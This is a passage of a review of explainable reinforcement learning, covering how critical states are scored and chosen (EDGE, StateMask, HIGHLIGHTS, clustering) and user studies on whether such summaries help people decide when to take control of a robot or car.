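The proxies tracked the true loss loosely, and differently in each game. In Beamrider, one random action hardly affected the A3C agent unless the proxy was above 5, but sixteen did noticeable damage even at a proxy of 1. Many moments with the highest proxy values had a true criticality of about zero for up to four random actions. In Pong, the A3C agent won almost every point, yet its proxy did not rise steadily with the true loss and seemed too low for moments scored between 4 and 8. The proxy can therefore be unreliable even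 when the agent plays almost perfectly. For the APE-X agent in Pong, the 95% limit was often lower for 32 random actions than for 16. The agent sometimes kept playing badly after the random actions stopped and lost a second point, and in some cases this was more likely after 16 than after 32.

The limits still held up when Grushin and colleagues recalculated them from 800 of the moments and checked them on the other 200. Across the 24 combinations of game, agent and n, the loss stayed below the limit in 93% to 100% of cases, against a target of 95%. But a limit can be reliable because it is loose. If a proxy is often low at dangerous moments, the calibration produces small margins for safe moments too, and a supervisor gets needless warnings.

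A more practical test is whether the margin shrinks before a disaster. In 100 games of Beamrider, Grushin and colleagues recorded the average margin over the whole game and shortly before the agent's ship was destroyed.

| Agent | Loss tolerated | 1 step before | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
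| A3C | 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |

The A3C agent's margin was already well below average four steps before the end. The APE-X agent's margin was still about average at that point and dropped only in the last two steps.

For the A3C agent, 47% of the losses came when the margin was among the smallest 5%. Grushin and colleagues suggest that a person who supervised only those moments could prevent almost half of the agent's losses. Picking 5% of moments at random would catch about 5% of losses, so the score is informative. However, the figure for the APE-X agent was 22%, and both figures are for the moment just before destruction, when a person would have a fraction of a second to act. Both were also calculated from the proxy itself, as the share of losses that followed one of its highest 5% of values, so they are evidence for the raw gap. The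 margin adds a scale that people can interpret. Grushin and colleagues leave a study with human supervisors to future work.

### Learning which steps can be left to chance

Another group of methods trains a separate model to find the steps that matter. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) fits a model that predicts an episode's final reward from a recording of it. The model's last stage is a linear regression with one weight per time step, and a large weight marks an important step. EDGE needs only recorded states, actions and rewards, so it works even if nobody can run the agent again. But its basic version gives the same weights to every episode, so it picks out step numbers that tend to matter rather than situations that matter.

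To check the chosen steps, Guo and colleagues replayed each episode up to the longest unbroken run of chosen steps, forced random actions there, and let the agent finish the game. In all three games they tested (Pong and two simulated contests between robots), random actions at EDGE's steps changed the outcome more, relative to the number of steps, than random actions at steps chosen by other explanation methods. They also report that, in a user study, EDGE helped people identify good policies and investigate failures better than explanations of individual actions did.

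*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network, the mask, which observes each state and either lets the agent act normally or replaces its action with a random one. The mask is trained to keep the total reward as close as possible to the agent's usual total while randomising at least a set share of steps. The steps where it lets the agent act normally are the important ones. In ten games, the masked agents' average reward differed from the original by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at most. StateMask doesn't need Q-values, but it does need access to the agent's observations, a way to query the agent for actions, and the agent's environment or a simulator for training.

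Cheng and colleagues compared the mask with a score from lazy-MDPs. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes this method as giving the agent an extra "lazy" action and training it to switch between acting for itself and leaving the choice to a default, so the method requires training in an altered environment. Its score is the highest Q-value minus the expected one, which is close to the best-to-average gap. The table gives the fall in the agent's win rate, in percentage points, when an attack targeted the agent's actions at the 10% of steps each method chose.

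| Game | Lazy-MDP gap | EDGE | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 36.2 | 63.0 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (a robot runner against a blocker) | 28.9 | 2.6 | 35.9 |
| Connect 4 | 22.6 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | 25.2 | 0.3 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 72.0 | 70.0 | 83.0 |

The steps chosen using the gap mattered in every game, but disrupting those chosen using StateMask did more damage. StateMask's lead was large in Pong and between 5 and 13 points elsewhere. The test favours StateMask somewhat, because its mask was trained on exactly this kind of disruption. Cheng and colleagues also tested choosing steps by the value of the state, V(s), and disrupting those steps lowered the win rate in Pong by only 0.4 points. They attribute that method to the two 2018 papers, but those papers score states by the spread between actions, so the lazy-MDP column is the fairer comparison for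 them.

A mask can also miss states whose effects cancel out. If randomising one step loses a point and randomising another gains one, randomising both leaves the total unchanged, so the mask may mark both as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

In the StateMask user study, 41 participants watched videos of a simulated penalty contest in which each method had highlighted its critical steps, and chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. Of these participants, 71% chose StateMask when the agent was nearly optimal and 59% when it was weaker. The study used a convenience sample, and 29% of the participants were experts in explainable reinforcement learning. The question measured agreement with intuition, so the answers don't show whether the explanations helped anyone judge the agents more accurately.

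*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the mask's training by assuming that in every state a random action is on average no better than following the policy, so masking can only lower the reward. The mask is then trained to maximise reward, with a small bonus for every step it randomises. This mask trained faster than the original and identified the important steps about as accurately. The assumption means that true criticality for one random action is never negative, so it fails for the car that holds its speed behind the braking vehicle. In the StateMask experiments, a similar design that maximised reward did worse than the original on poorly trained agents. RICE uses the critical states to improve the agent, not to inform a viewer. It restarts training from a mixture of those states and the normal starting points, so it needs an environment that can be reset to a chosen state.

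### When doubt marks a critical state

Measured outcomes also help explain why studies can link critical states to either low or high entropy. Huang and colleagues take low entropy as the sign of a critical state, while Shen and colleagues found higher entropy at the critical states of their web-searching agents. Shen and colleagues could not list every action, since a search query can be any string of words. To estimate entropy, they sampled several queries at each state and averaged how improbable the queries were under the agent's model, adjusting for length.

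Critical states had higher entropy than uncritical ones, with a medium to large effect size (Cliff's δ = 0.42). Barring ties, a randomly drawn critical state has higher entropy than a randomly drawn uncritical one about 71% of the time. That is good enough to direct training, where the paper's method reached higher accuracy than the standard one while updating the agent on 72% fewer actions. But using entropy alone to choose clips would still put many states in the wrong group.

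Both findings can hold because an agent's entropy at the same critical state changes as it learns. Suppose an agent must choose between two searches, one that leads to the right answer, worth 1, and one that leads to a wrong answer, worth 0. The table compares an agent that picks each search half the time, one that has learned to pick the right search 99% of the time, and one that has learned to pick the wrong search 99% of the time.

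| Measure | Unsure | Has learned it | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spread of outcomes, as Shen and colleagues measure it | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| True criticality, one random action | 0 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Best-to-worst gap, with correct Q-values | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows that the choice matters equally to all three agents. Shen and colleagues' agents resemble the first column at their critical states, and the driving policies that Huang and colleagues trained resemble the second. Entropy cannot distinguish the second agent from the third, and ranking states by true criticality would put the third agent's mistake below a state where nothing is at stake. The third agent's learned Q-values probably rank the two searches in the wrong order, but the gap between them can be just as wide. A summary chosen by the gap could then include this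 state, and a viewer who knew the right answer would see the mistake.

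## Turning scored states into a summary a person can watch

An agent's highest-scoring states make a poor summary of its behaviour. A car closing on a braking lorry passes through a dozen nearly identical states in a second or two, and because they all score high, one event can fill the whole list. Keeping one state from each event may not be enough. The most serious mistakes in a task are often all of one kind, so the list could still show ten separate cases of closing on a braking lorry. Huang and colleagues warn that a policy's critical states can be very similar in practice.

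A viewer also learns little from a single frame. A picture of a car two lengths behind a lorry does not show whether the gap is closing or whether the car has begun to brake. Amir and Amir therefore build their summaries from clips of consecutive states and the actions the agent took in them. They include each clip because of the score of a key state it contains.

### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

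The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm builds the summary while the agent acts in a simulator. It keeps two things in memory. One is a list of the most recent states and actions, as long as one clip. The other is a priority queue, which holds up to k clips and gives up the one with the lowest score when a better one needs the space. At every step of every simulation, the algorithm does the following:

1. It lets the agent act and adds the new state and action to the recent list, deleting the oldest entry if the list is full.
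2. It scores the state by the best-to-worst gap.
3. If too few steps have passed since it last accepted a key state, it skips step 4.
4. If the queue has room, it accepts the state. If the queue is full, it accepts the state only when its score is higher than the lowest in the queue, and deletes the clip with that lowest score.
5. A fixed number of steps after accepting a state, it saves the recent list as that state's clip.

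For Pac-Man, Amir and Amir chose five clips of 40 states each from 50 simulated games. Each clip has the 29 states before a key state, the key state itself and the 10 states after it. They required at least 50 steps between key states. However many games it simulates, the algorithm stores at most 240 states at once, which are the five clips and the 40 most recent states.

A short invented run shows how the queue works. In it, k is 2, each clip is three states long (the key state and one on either side), and key states must be at least three steps apart. For each state of a car, the table gives the distance to the vehicle ahead in car lengths, capped at ten, and the number of lanes the car still has to cross to reach the one it needs.

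| Step | Situation | Car lengths to vehicle ahead | Lanes to cross | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Empty road | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Junction coming up | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | Junction closer | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | Empty road | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | Van ahead brakes | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | Van still braking | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 9–10 | Empty road | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | Lorry ahead brakes | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 12 | Empty road | 10 | 0 | 1 |

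Steps 1 and 4 enter the queue because it has room. Step 7 scores 8, so it replaces step 1, which has the lowest score in the queue. Step 8 comes too soon after step 7 to count. Step 10 scores only 1 and changes nothing. Step 11 scores 10 and replaces step 4, the junction, whose score of 6 is now the lowest. The finished summary shows a van braking and a lorry braking, but not how the car handles a junction.

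Step 8 also shows a weakness of choosing clips on the fly. It scores higher than step 7 but cannot become a key state, because the algorithm accepts the first state that scores high enough to enter the queue rather than waiting for the peak. The viewer still sees step 8 here, as the last state of the clip around step 7. With the Pac-Man settings, though, a state 11 to 20 steps after an accepted one can never appear in the summary, whatever its score, and a state 21 to 49 steps after can appear only in the build-up to a later clip.

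The published pseudo-code also carries the list of recent states over from one game to the next. If a game ends four steps after a key state, the last six states of that clip will come from the start of the next game, unless the programmer prevents this. This would affect clips of the moments just before Pac-Man loses, which a viewer may particularly want to see.

Amir and Amir chose an online algorithm because it saves time and memory and can run while the agent is still learning, without extra overhead. They made their summaries after training, though, because a summary made during learning would mix scores from a beginner's Q-values with scores from an expert's. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, adapted the method to work offline for agents with deep neural networks. An offline program can compare all the scores before it chooses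 any clips.

### Keeping the clips different

The minimum interval stops one event from filling the summary, but it does nothing about the van and the lorry. In step 4, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares a new state with the clip it most resembles, rather than with the lowest-scoring clip, and replaces the similar clip if the new state scores higher. A less important scene can then stay in the summary as long as no similar scene scores higher.

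This needs a measure of how far apart two states are, and Amir and Amir suggest the straight-line distance between the lists of numbers that describe them. In the invented run, using key states only, the queue again starts with the empty road and the junction. The braking van at step 7 is 8 units from the empty road and 8.2 from the junction, so it is compared with the empty road and replaces it, because it scores 8 and the empty road scores 1. At step 10 the empty road returns and is compared with the junction, but it isn't added because it scores 1 and the junction scores 6. The lorry at step 11 is only 1 unit from the van and replaces it, with a score of 10 against 8. The summary now shows the junction and the lorry.

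The result is fragile. If another vehicle had been nine car lengths ahead at the junction, the van would have been 7.3 units from the junction and would have replaced the junction, not the empty road. The empty road would then have stayed in the summary to the end, since nothing resembling it scores more than 1, and half the summary would have shown uneventful driving. The result also depends on the units. The distance above treats one lane as equal to one car length. If the researcher had measured the gap in metres, lane differences would have had little effect on the distance.

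Any rule of this kind has to trade importance against variety. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) uses one that leans further towards variety. When there is one clip too many, the rule keeps the set with the greatest product of the largest and smallest distances between any two clips. Given the junction, the van and the lorry, it would keep the junction and the van, even though the lorry scores higher than the van, because the van is further from the junction.

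HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped viewers tell apart two Pac-Man agents of similar skill better than the basic version did, but the variety it adds depends on how well its measure of distance between states matches the differences people see. If a car's state records only lane, speed and gap, the algorithm will treat two scenes with the same values as duplicates, even if only one of them has a cyclist.

### Grouping states by the network's own features

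Huang and colleagues grouped the 1,000 highest-scoring states from each driving policy's 10,000-step run into ten clusters, so they did not have to choose a distance by hand. They then showed what the policy does in each cluster's highest-scoring state.

The sorting used the output of the policy network's last hidden layer. A neural network transforms its input in stages, and the last hidden layer holds the numbers from which the final stage computes the action. The clustering method, k-means++, treats each state's numbers as a point in space. It picks ten starting centres, favouring points far from those already picked, and assigns every state to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The starting centres are partly random, so two runs on the same 1,000 states can produce different summaries.

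This procedure keeps only the top 10% of states before clustering them for variety, so a kind of scene that never reaches the top 10% cannot appear in the summary, even if the agent meets it often. In the invented run, the three highest-scoring steps (7, 8 and 11) are all braking scenes, so keeping only those would lose the junction before clustering began. Keeping the top five would add the junction, at steps 4 and 5. If the network's features separated the scenes as clearly as the two numbers in the table do, one cluster would hold the junction and the other the braking vehicles, and the summary would match the one from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

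| | HIGHLIGHTS | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs, besides Q-values | A simulator | A simulator and a distance between states | Recorded states and the output of the network's last hidden layer |
| Holds in memory | The k clips and the recent list | The same | The whole pool of recorded states |
| Can leave out | Kinds of scene that score lower, and peaks soon after a key state | High-scoring states that resemble a higher-scoring one, and peaks soon after a key state | Everything below the cut, and all but one state in each cluster |

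The clustering, unlike the scoring, requires access to the policy network's internals. An outside inspector who can only query a company's network could score states but not cluster them this way.

The network's features have one advantage over hand-picked numbers. The last hidden layer feeds directly into the choice of action, so states that are close together there usually lead to similar actions. States with similar lanes and gaps may lead to different actions. Suppose the car had reacted late and bumped the van at step 7 but stopped cleanly behind the lorry at step 11. With a distance based on lanes and gaps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would still have replaced the van with the lorry, and the viewer would have seen only the clean stop. The network's features would be more likely to separate the two scenes if the car braked in one and held its speed in the other.

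However, the features contain only distinctions the network has learned. If it responds to a child at the kerb exactly as it does to a litter bin, the two scenes will probably share a cluster, and the viewer will see at most one of them.

All three procedures return a fixed number of states, however many kinds of critical moment the task has. Ten clusters produce ten states even if there are only four kinds, and if there are thirty, some kinds must share a cluster. Amir and Amir suggest that future work look instead for the smallest summary that meets some standard, such as how much of the range of possible states it covers. Cluster sizes also give information about frequency that the scores lack. A designer could print each cluster's size beside its state, so that viewers know whether the policy met such scenes often or only a few times in 10,000 steps.

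### What appears on the screen

How much a viewer learns from the selected states depends on how the designer presents them. Amir and Amir turned their clips into short looping videos and removed the game's running score so that viewers had to judge the agent by how it played. Huang and colleagues showed the policy's behaviour in individual states. These are quicker to look at than videos and may be enough for a highway seen from above, but the viewer has to work out what has just happened from the positions of the cars.

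A longer clip supplies that context but hides the important moment among ordinary ones. While trying out displays, Sequeira and Gervasio noticed that users sometimes could not tell which part of a clip was the highlight, especially in fast-moving tasks. They made each clip fade in and out around its key state and placed that state in the middle, whereas the Pac-Man clips put it three-quarters of the way through. Centring the clip on a decision leaves more time to see what came of it, while a long build-up shows how the agent got into the situation. The right length also depends on the task. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) set HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to produce 20 highlights with a context length of 5 for a small grid world in which an agent finds a key and unlocks a door.

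Designers can also add information to the clips. Huber and colleagues overlaid their Pac-Man clips with saliency maps, which colour the parts of the screen that most influence the agent's choice. The maps helped viewers identify some aspects of an agent's strategy but in most cases did not significantly improve the viewers' performance.

Amir and Amir expect video clips to suit physical agents such as robots and cars, but perhaps not virtual ones such as personal assistants, whose states might have to be shown as lists of features. A table of forty consecutive states, each with dozens of entries, would be much harder to follow than forty frames of Pac-Man.

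Admoni and colleagues propose a written summary. A program describes every observation and action in words, and a language model reads the descriptions of whole episodes and writes an account of the agent's habits. The method does not score states. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred these accounts to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, though they were not significantly better at matching an account to the right agent than at matching a video. A written account can also contain things that never happened. One described an agent as frequently checking for walls, and every expert who reviewed that claim rejected it. Even a badly chosen clip shows something the agent did. The method also depends on a program that can put states into words, which is simple to write for a grid of keys and doors and much harder for a busy street.

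### Other ways to choose

Q-value scores are one of several criteria for choosing what to show. The simplest alternative is to sample clips at random from the agent's runs, so common situations appear most often. Amir and Amir used such summaries as a baseline, as did Huber and colleagues. Sequeira and Gervasio select the states the agent visits most and least, those where its actions vary most and least, and those it values more or less than all the states that can follow.

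Another approach is to choose the states from which a viewer could best work out the rest of the policy. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested this with computer models standing in for the viewer. Reconstruction was worse when the states were chosen using a different model from the one used to reconstruct the policy, and their study with people suggested that people reason differently in different tasks. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) applies the idea to whole sets of runs. For each candidate set, it trains a group of networks on that set alone to approximate the agent's Q-values, then scores the set using runs held back from training.

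In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2023) look for intermediate goals. They group states that the policy is likely to move between, then select the states that lie on many of its most likely paths out of each group. In a maze of four rooms, these are the doorways. A gap score might well miss a doorway, because an agent that takes one wrong step there can usually step back and lose little reward.

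To compare two agents, *I Don't Think So* (2021) proposes showing the states where they would act differently. The paper notes that separate highlights of a strong agent and a weak one can look alike, because both may act the same way in the moments that matter most to each.

Surveys group these methods differently. *A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Amitai and Amir, 2023) recognises three kinds of explanation of an agent's overall behaviour, and separates methods that demonstrate the policy from interpretable representations and rules. Saulières divides policy summaries more finely, by what the viewer receives. HIGHLIGHTS is one of 13 works that present sequences, while the robot study is one of eight that present critical states, so someone looking for work on gaps between Q-values has to search both groups.

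## Deciding whether to use a robot and when to take control

Huang and colleagues designed their 2018 method to help a viewer decide whether to use a robot and then when to take control of it. They consider two sets of states, those the viewer finds critical and those the policy scores as critical. Nobody can write down the viewer's set, which may differ between viewers, so a computer cannot compare the two. They therefore show the viewer the policy's set and let the viewer make the comparison.

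A viewer can find three kinds of error. The policy may miss a critical state, failing to score as critical a state that matters to the viewer. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car that has not learned to stop at a red light. The policy may also score a state as critical when the viewer sees nothing at stake, as when a car strongly prefers to slow down with plenty of room ahead. Finally, it may take the wrong action in a state that is critical, such as speeding up behind a braking lorry. Huang and colleagues think any of these errors can justify refusing to use the robot. Missed and spurious critical states suggest that the robot has failed to learn something basic about the task, even if it has not had an accident.

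In one example, a car's summary shows it stopping at a red light, for a pedestrian on a crossing, and at an empty crossing. One viewer refuses to ride because the car had no reason to stop at the empty crossing. Another accepts the ride but is ready to take the wheel if someone crosses the road away from a marked crossing, having noticed that the summary doesn't show that situation.

### The rule for taking control

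For a viewer who accepts the robot, the same comparison gives a rule for every state that comes up.

| Does the viewer find the state critical? | Does the policy score it as critical? | What the viewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Leave the robot alone, because any action will do |
| Yes | Yes | Leave it alone, because the viewer has approved what it does there |
| Yes | No | Take control immediately |

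Someone who has not seen the summary cannot tell the last two rows apart, because in both something is at stake and the robot might make a mistake.

The instruction to take control immediately is safest for policies trained with an entropy bonus, as Huang and colleagues' were. Suppose a car has learned that stopping at a red light is worth 10 and driving on is worth 9.9. If it follows a softmax policy with a temperature of 1, it stops only 52% of the time, and the viewer is right to step in. If it always takes its highest-valued action, it stops every time, and the viewer doesn't need to step in. The low score is a good reason to distrust the car, but it does not show whether the car will stop.

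Leaving the robot alone in a shared critical state also involves some guessing. Each driving summary had ten states, so a viewer on the road will almost never meet one they have already seen and must decide whether the new state is similar enough. Even the first row has exceptions. A car that stops abruptly at an empty crossing may be hit from behind, so a viewer who saw nothing at stake there might still care about the action.

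Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method demands a lot of the viewer, who must know the task well and work out which other states the policy would score as critical. They expect drivers and factory engineers to know enough, but not necessarily people who supervise more complex tasks. They suggest modelling how people generalise from the examples, then showing further states, critical or not, to correct misunderstandings.

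### Pong with errors put in by hand

Huang and colleagues' first study tested how people react to each kind of error. They built small sets of Pong states by hand, without training an agent, and presented them as the critical states of a policy. Each set had at most one error and at least one critical state in which the policy acted correctly.

They recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned each to one of six conditions:

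- a correct set;
- a set with a missed critical state, in which the paddle had to move up at once to reach the ball;
- a set with a spurious critical state;
- a set with a milder spurious state;
- a set in which the policy took a wrong action in a critical state;
- no states at all, only the statement "this policy wins in 95% of cases".

Participants first looked at six test states and picked those in which they thought it was critical to take a particular action. They agreed on two, and in both the ball had almost reached the policy's paddle. They then saw the material for their condition, rated their trust in the robot, and said whether they would take control in each of the six states.

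Compared with people who saw the correct set, those who saw a wrong action trusted the robot less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). They also took control more often in one of the two critical states (p = 0.05) and in a weakly critical state (p < 0.01). The result in the weakly critical state suggests that seeing a mistake made people wary of the robot beyond the situation in which it had failed.

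Missed and spurious states did not significantly lower any of the three ratings. People who saw a set with these errors took control somewhat more often in the two critical states than people who saw the correct set, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). Huang and colleagues suggest that people assumed the policy could also handle the critical states they had not been shown, because Pong is so simple.

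The study was too small to settle whether these errors have an effect. If the 72 people were divided evenly, each condition had twelve. If six of twelve took control of a policy after seeing the correct set and ten of twelve did after seeing a faulty one, the t test Huang and colleagues used would give a p-value of about 0.09. The difference would be significant only if at least eleven took control after seeing the faulty set. A missed critical state could therefore have changed the behaviour of a third of the viewers without the study reliably detecting it.

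The correct set did not produce appropriate trust either. Almost half of the people who saw it chose to take control, even though they had seen the policy act correctly in states like both critical test states. They took control less often than people who had only read about the 95% win rate, but Huang and colleagues report this difference as a trend that was not significant.

The win rate is also a stronger baseline than it may appear. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 112 people online to judge whether robots could do household jobs such as moving a bottle to a refrigerator. Participants saw different combinations of success rates and descriptions of typical failures, each for the requested job or a similar one. Their trust rose with the success rate, as an expert would expect. Every kind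 of information made them feel better informed, success rates more so than descriptions of failures, though they valued both highly. In the Pong study, viewers saw either a win rate or a set of states, never both, so the study does not show how much the states would add for an owner who could use both to decide whether to use a robot.

### Two driving policies that crash about equally often

The second study used two real policies, which Huang and colleagues trained to steer a car along a simulated highway, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The longer-trained policy crashed once every 700 time steps on average, and the other once every 640. Some crashes were unavoidable, because the policies could only steer and every other car was slower. The less-trained policy also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other had learned to handle.

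Sixty people, again from Mechanical Turk, judged both policies. Twenty saw ten critical states per policy, chosen by the clustering procedure described in the previous section. Another 20 saw a one-minute recording of each policy driving, and the remaining 20 saw each policy's behaviour in randomly chosen states. The recordings and random states stood in for what a passenger would happen to see during a ride. All the better policy's critical states looked reasonable. Two of the less-trained policy's critical states were spurious, and its critical states were generally simpler traffic scenes.

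Participants rated five statements about each policy, then said how likely they would be to take control in nine test states, on a scale from 1 to 5. Huang and colleagues considered seven of the nine critical, including two that the less-trained policy could not handle. They counted trust as appropriate if people trusted the better policy more and took control of it less often.

People who saw critical states rated the better policy higher on all five statements, but most of the differences were not significant. The exception was agreement with what the robot treated as crucial, which was significantly higher for the better policy (F(1,19) = 7.92, p = 0.01). The evidence that the difference in stated trust between the two policies depended on what people had seen was weak (F(2,57) = 2.37, p = 0.1). People who saw critical states apparently noticed that some of the other policy's critical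 states made no sense, as viewers in the Pong study could, but this did not clearly lower stated trust in either study.

The results for taking control were stronger. Across the seven critical test states combined, how much more ready people were to take control of one policy than the other depended on what they had seen (F(2,777) = 5.30, p = 0.005). People who saw critical states were significantly more ready to take control of the worse policy than the better one (p = 0.001), but people who saw the recording or the random states were not. Huang and colleagues conclude that critical states help people match their trust to a policy's quality.

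Sixty people judged two policies in seven states, giving 840 answers. The number 777 in that result shows that the test treated these answers as almost entirely separate, adjusting only for how ready each person is to take control in general. But someone who dislikes the worse policy will probably say so in all seven states, so their seven answers are closer to one opinion than to seven. Averaging each person's answers for each policy before running the test would avoid the problem, and the result might have been weaker.

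It is also debatable whether a large gap in trust was appropriate. The worse policy crashed only about 9% more often than the other, so a passenger who trusted them equally would not have been far wrong about the overall danger. Huang and colleagues treat the similar ratings from people who saw random states as a sign of badly calibrated trust. That is fair if the question is whether viewers noticed the gaps in one policy's abilities, but less fair if it is how dangerous each car was to ride in.

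### Better calibration or more trust

Critical states also made people less likely to take control of either policy than the recording or the random states did. For the better policy, this is probably an improvement. The worse policy failed in two of the seven test states, and people who had learned this from its summary should have been more likely than others to take control in those two and less likely in the other five. But the published pattern would also appear if the critical states had simply reassured people about both policies, and slightly less about the worse one.

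The following invented numbers show how both explanations fit. They use the study's scale from 1 to 5, where a higher number means the person is more likely to take control.

| Viewer | Better policy, all seven states | Worse policy, the two states where it fails | Worse policy, the other five states | Worse policy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw random states | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Learned where the worse policy fails | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
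| Was reassured, but less by the worse policy | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The last two rows have the same averages, but the viewer in the middle row would prevent the crashes, while the viewer in the bottom row would be less likely to prevent them than someone who had seen random states.

Separate results for the two states where the worse policy fails would distinguish between the explanations, but Huang and colleagues report their test only for the seven states combined. Their chart marks no significant difference at the first of those two states. They write that viewers of critical states consistently took control more for the worse policy, which sounds more like a general preference for one policy than knowledge of where the other would fail. Huang's thesis a year later reports the same two studies, with no new participants and no test of those two states.

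The result also depends on one pair of policies in one simulator, and on test states that the researchers picked. A set with more traffic that both policies could handle might have given a smaller difference. The study does show that ten well-chosen states can influence people's decisions about a robot more than a minute of ordinary driving does. It is still unclear whether that influence made the decisions safer.

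### An agent that starts in a different room

Huang and colleagues leave open whether people should trust a policy that performs well in training but has some critical states that make no sense. They suspect not, because such a policy will probably fail in situations that did not come up in training. Conversely, a policy's critical states may all look right and still reveal nothing about a new environment.

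In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach a goal in a grid of four connected rooms. An agent that did well from the room where it trained often failed from another. Mechanical Turk workers watched ten videos of an agent that always started in the same room, then answered questions about what it would do from elsewhere. One group saw randomly chosen runs, and a second saw the runs containing the ten states where the agent's entropy was lowest. For the third group, a separate program first steered the agent to varied places in the grid, and the videos showed what the agent did from there.

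| What people watched | Picked the agent's real behaviour out of three videos | Predicted correctly whether the agent would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 63% |
| Runs with critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Runs from varied places | 36% | 69% |

On the first task, people who watched random runs or critical states scored below the 33% expected from guessing. One of the two false videos showed an agent that always succeeded, and people who had only watched successes may well have picked it. Frost and colleagues had also noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. The differences on the second task were not significant. Each agent in that task could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms evenly, answering "fail" every time would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of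 the groups.

The groups were small, with ten people each on the first task and about twenty on the second. The study also differed from the driving study because Frost and colleagues chose critical states by entropy, the less reliable of Huang and colleagues' two scores, and asked people to predict behaviour rather than to take control. A better score would not have helped, because every run used for the critical states began in the training room and none reached the room where the test began. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent should therefore record it where it will work, or at least from a wide range of starting points.

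### The cost of stepping in

Participants in both of Huang and colleagues' studies faced no penalty for taking control, which may help explain why so many did it without needing to. In practice, a supervisor who keeps stepping in might as well do the job alone. Menkes, Hallak and Amir add a penalty in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*. At every step, the person can switch the agent off and act in its place for the next h steps, but incurs a penalty c each time. The best choice depends on how well the person and the agent would each do from that state, and the person usually does not know the agent's policy.

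Menkes and colleagues adapted this framework from *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022). In that paper, the agent works out which states the observer dislikes from the times the observer stopped it, and adjusts its behaviour to avoid them. Menkes and colleagues instead keep the agent fixed and try to teach the person.

The earlier highway example shows how the penalty for taking control changes the decision. Behind the braking vehicle, slowing down was worth 9 and holding speed was worth −100. Suppose the viewer would certainly slow down and thinks there is a probability p that the car will not. Taking control then gains 109p on average, minus a penalty c. If c is zero, any doubt justifies taking control. If c is 1, p must be above about 0.9%, and if c is 20, above about 18%. A Pong viewer who had seen one or two correct saves and was 95% sure of the next would have been right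 to take control, since there was no penalty for doing so. In the results, this decision would look like distrust even though the viewer had learned what the summary was meant to teach.

Menkes and colleagues tested their summaries on a simulated highway car with a deliberate flaw. It drove well in three of the four lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only ever accelerated or only ever braked. Each summary consisted of five episodes and was rated by how well a simple model trained on them predicted the car's actions in other episodes. A search program looked for the summary with the highest rating.

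After watching a summary, participants saw ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take control. Only the five pairs in which the agent was about to act badly in one of the scenes counted. The 160 participants did better after a high-rated summary than after a low-rated one (p = 0.02), and were more likely to recognise that the car needed help in the left lane.

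This design avoids one ambiguity of the earlier driving study. Because people had to choose between two scenes, distrusting the car everywhere did not help them, and they could only score higher by knowing where it would fail. But for the same reason, this study could not measure how often people would step in needlessly, which is the problem that motivates the framework. No group saw critical states and no group went without a summary, so the result does not show that these summaries work better than the 2018 method, or better than no summary. A flaw confined to one lane is also easier to learn than the scattered failures of a half-trained policy.

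In an earlier pilot study, participants saw a summary of one agent's behaviour and then had to pick that agent out from others that behaved differently. If the summary contained collisions, they tended to choose an agent that collided, whatever its speed or use of lanes. As with the wrong actions in Pong, people remembered the accident and paid less attention to the circumstances, a bias that matters for any summary with crashes in it.

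### Telling, watching and asking for help

*Should I take over?* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether telling drivers what a car can and cannot do helps them decide when to take control. In a driving simulator, 28 people watched a partially automated car drive through city traffic and pressed a button whenever they thought it could no longer handle the traffic. Half of them had first read about the car's functions and limits, but this did not appear to help them decide correctly. With about 14 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives some reason to show people what a car does instead of describing it.

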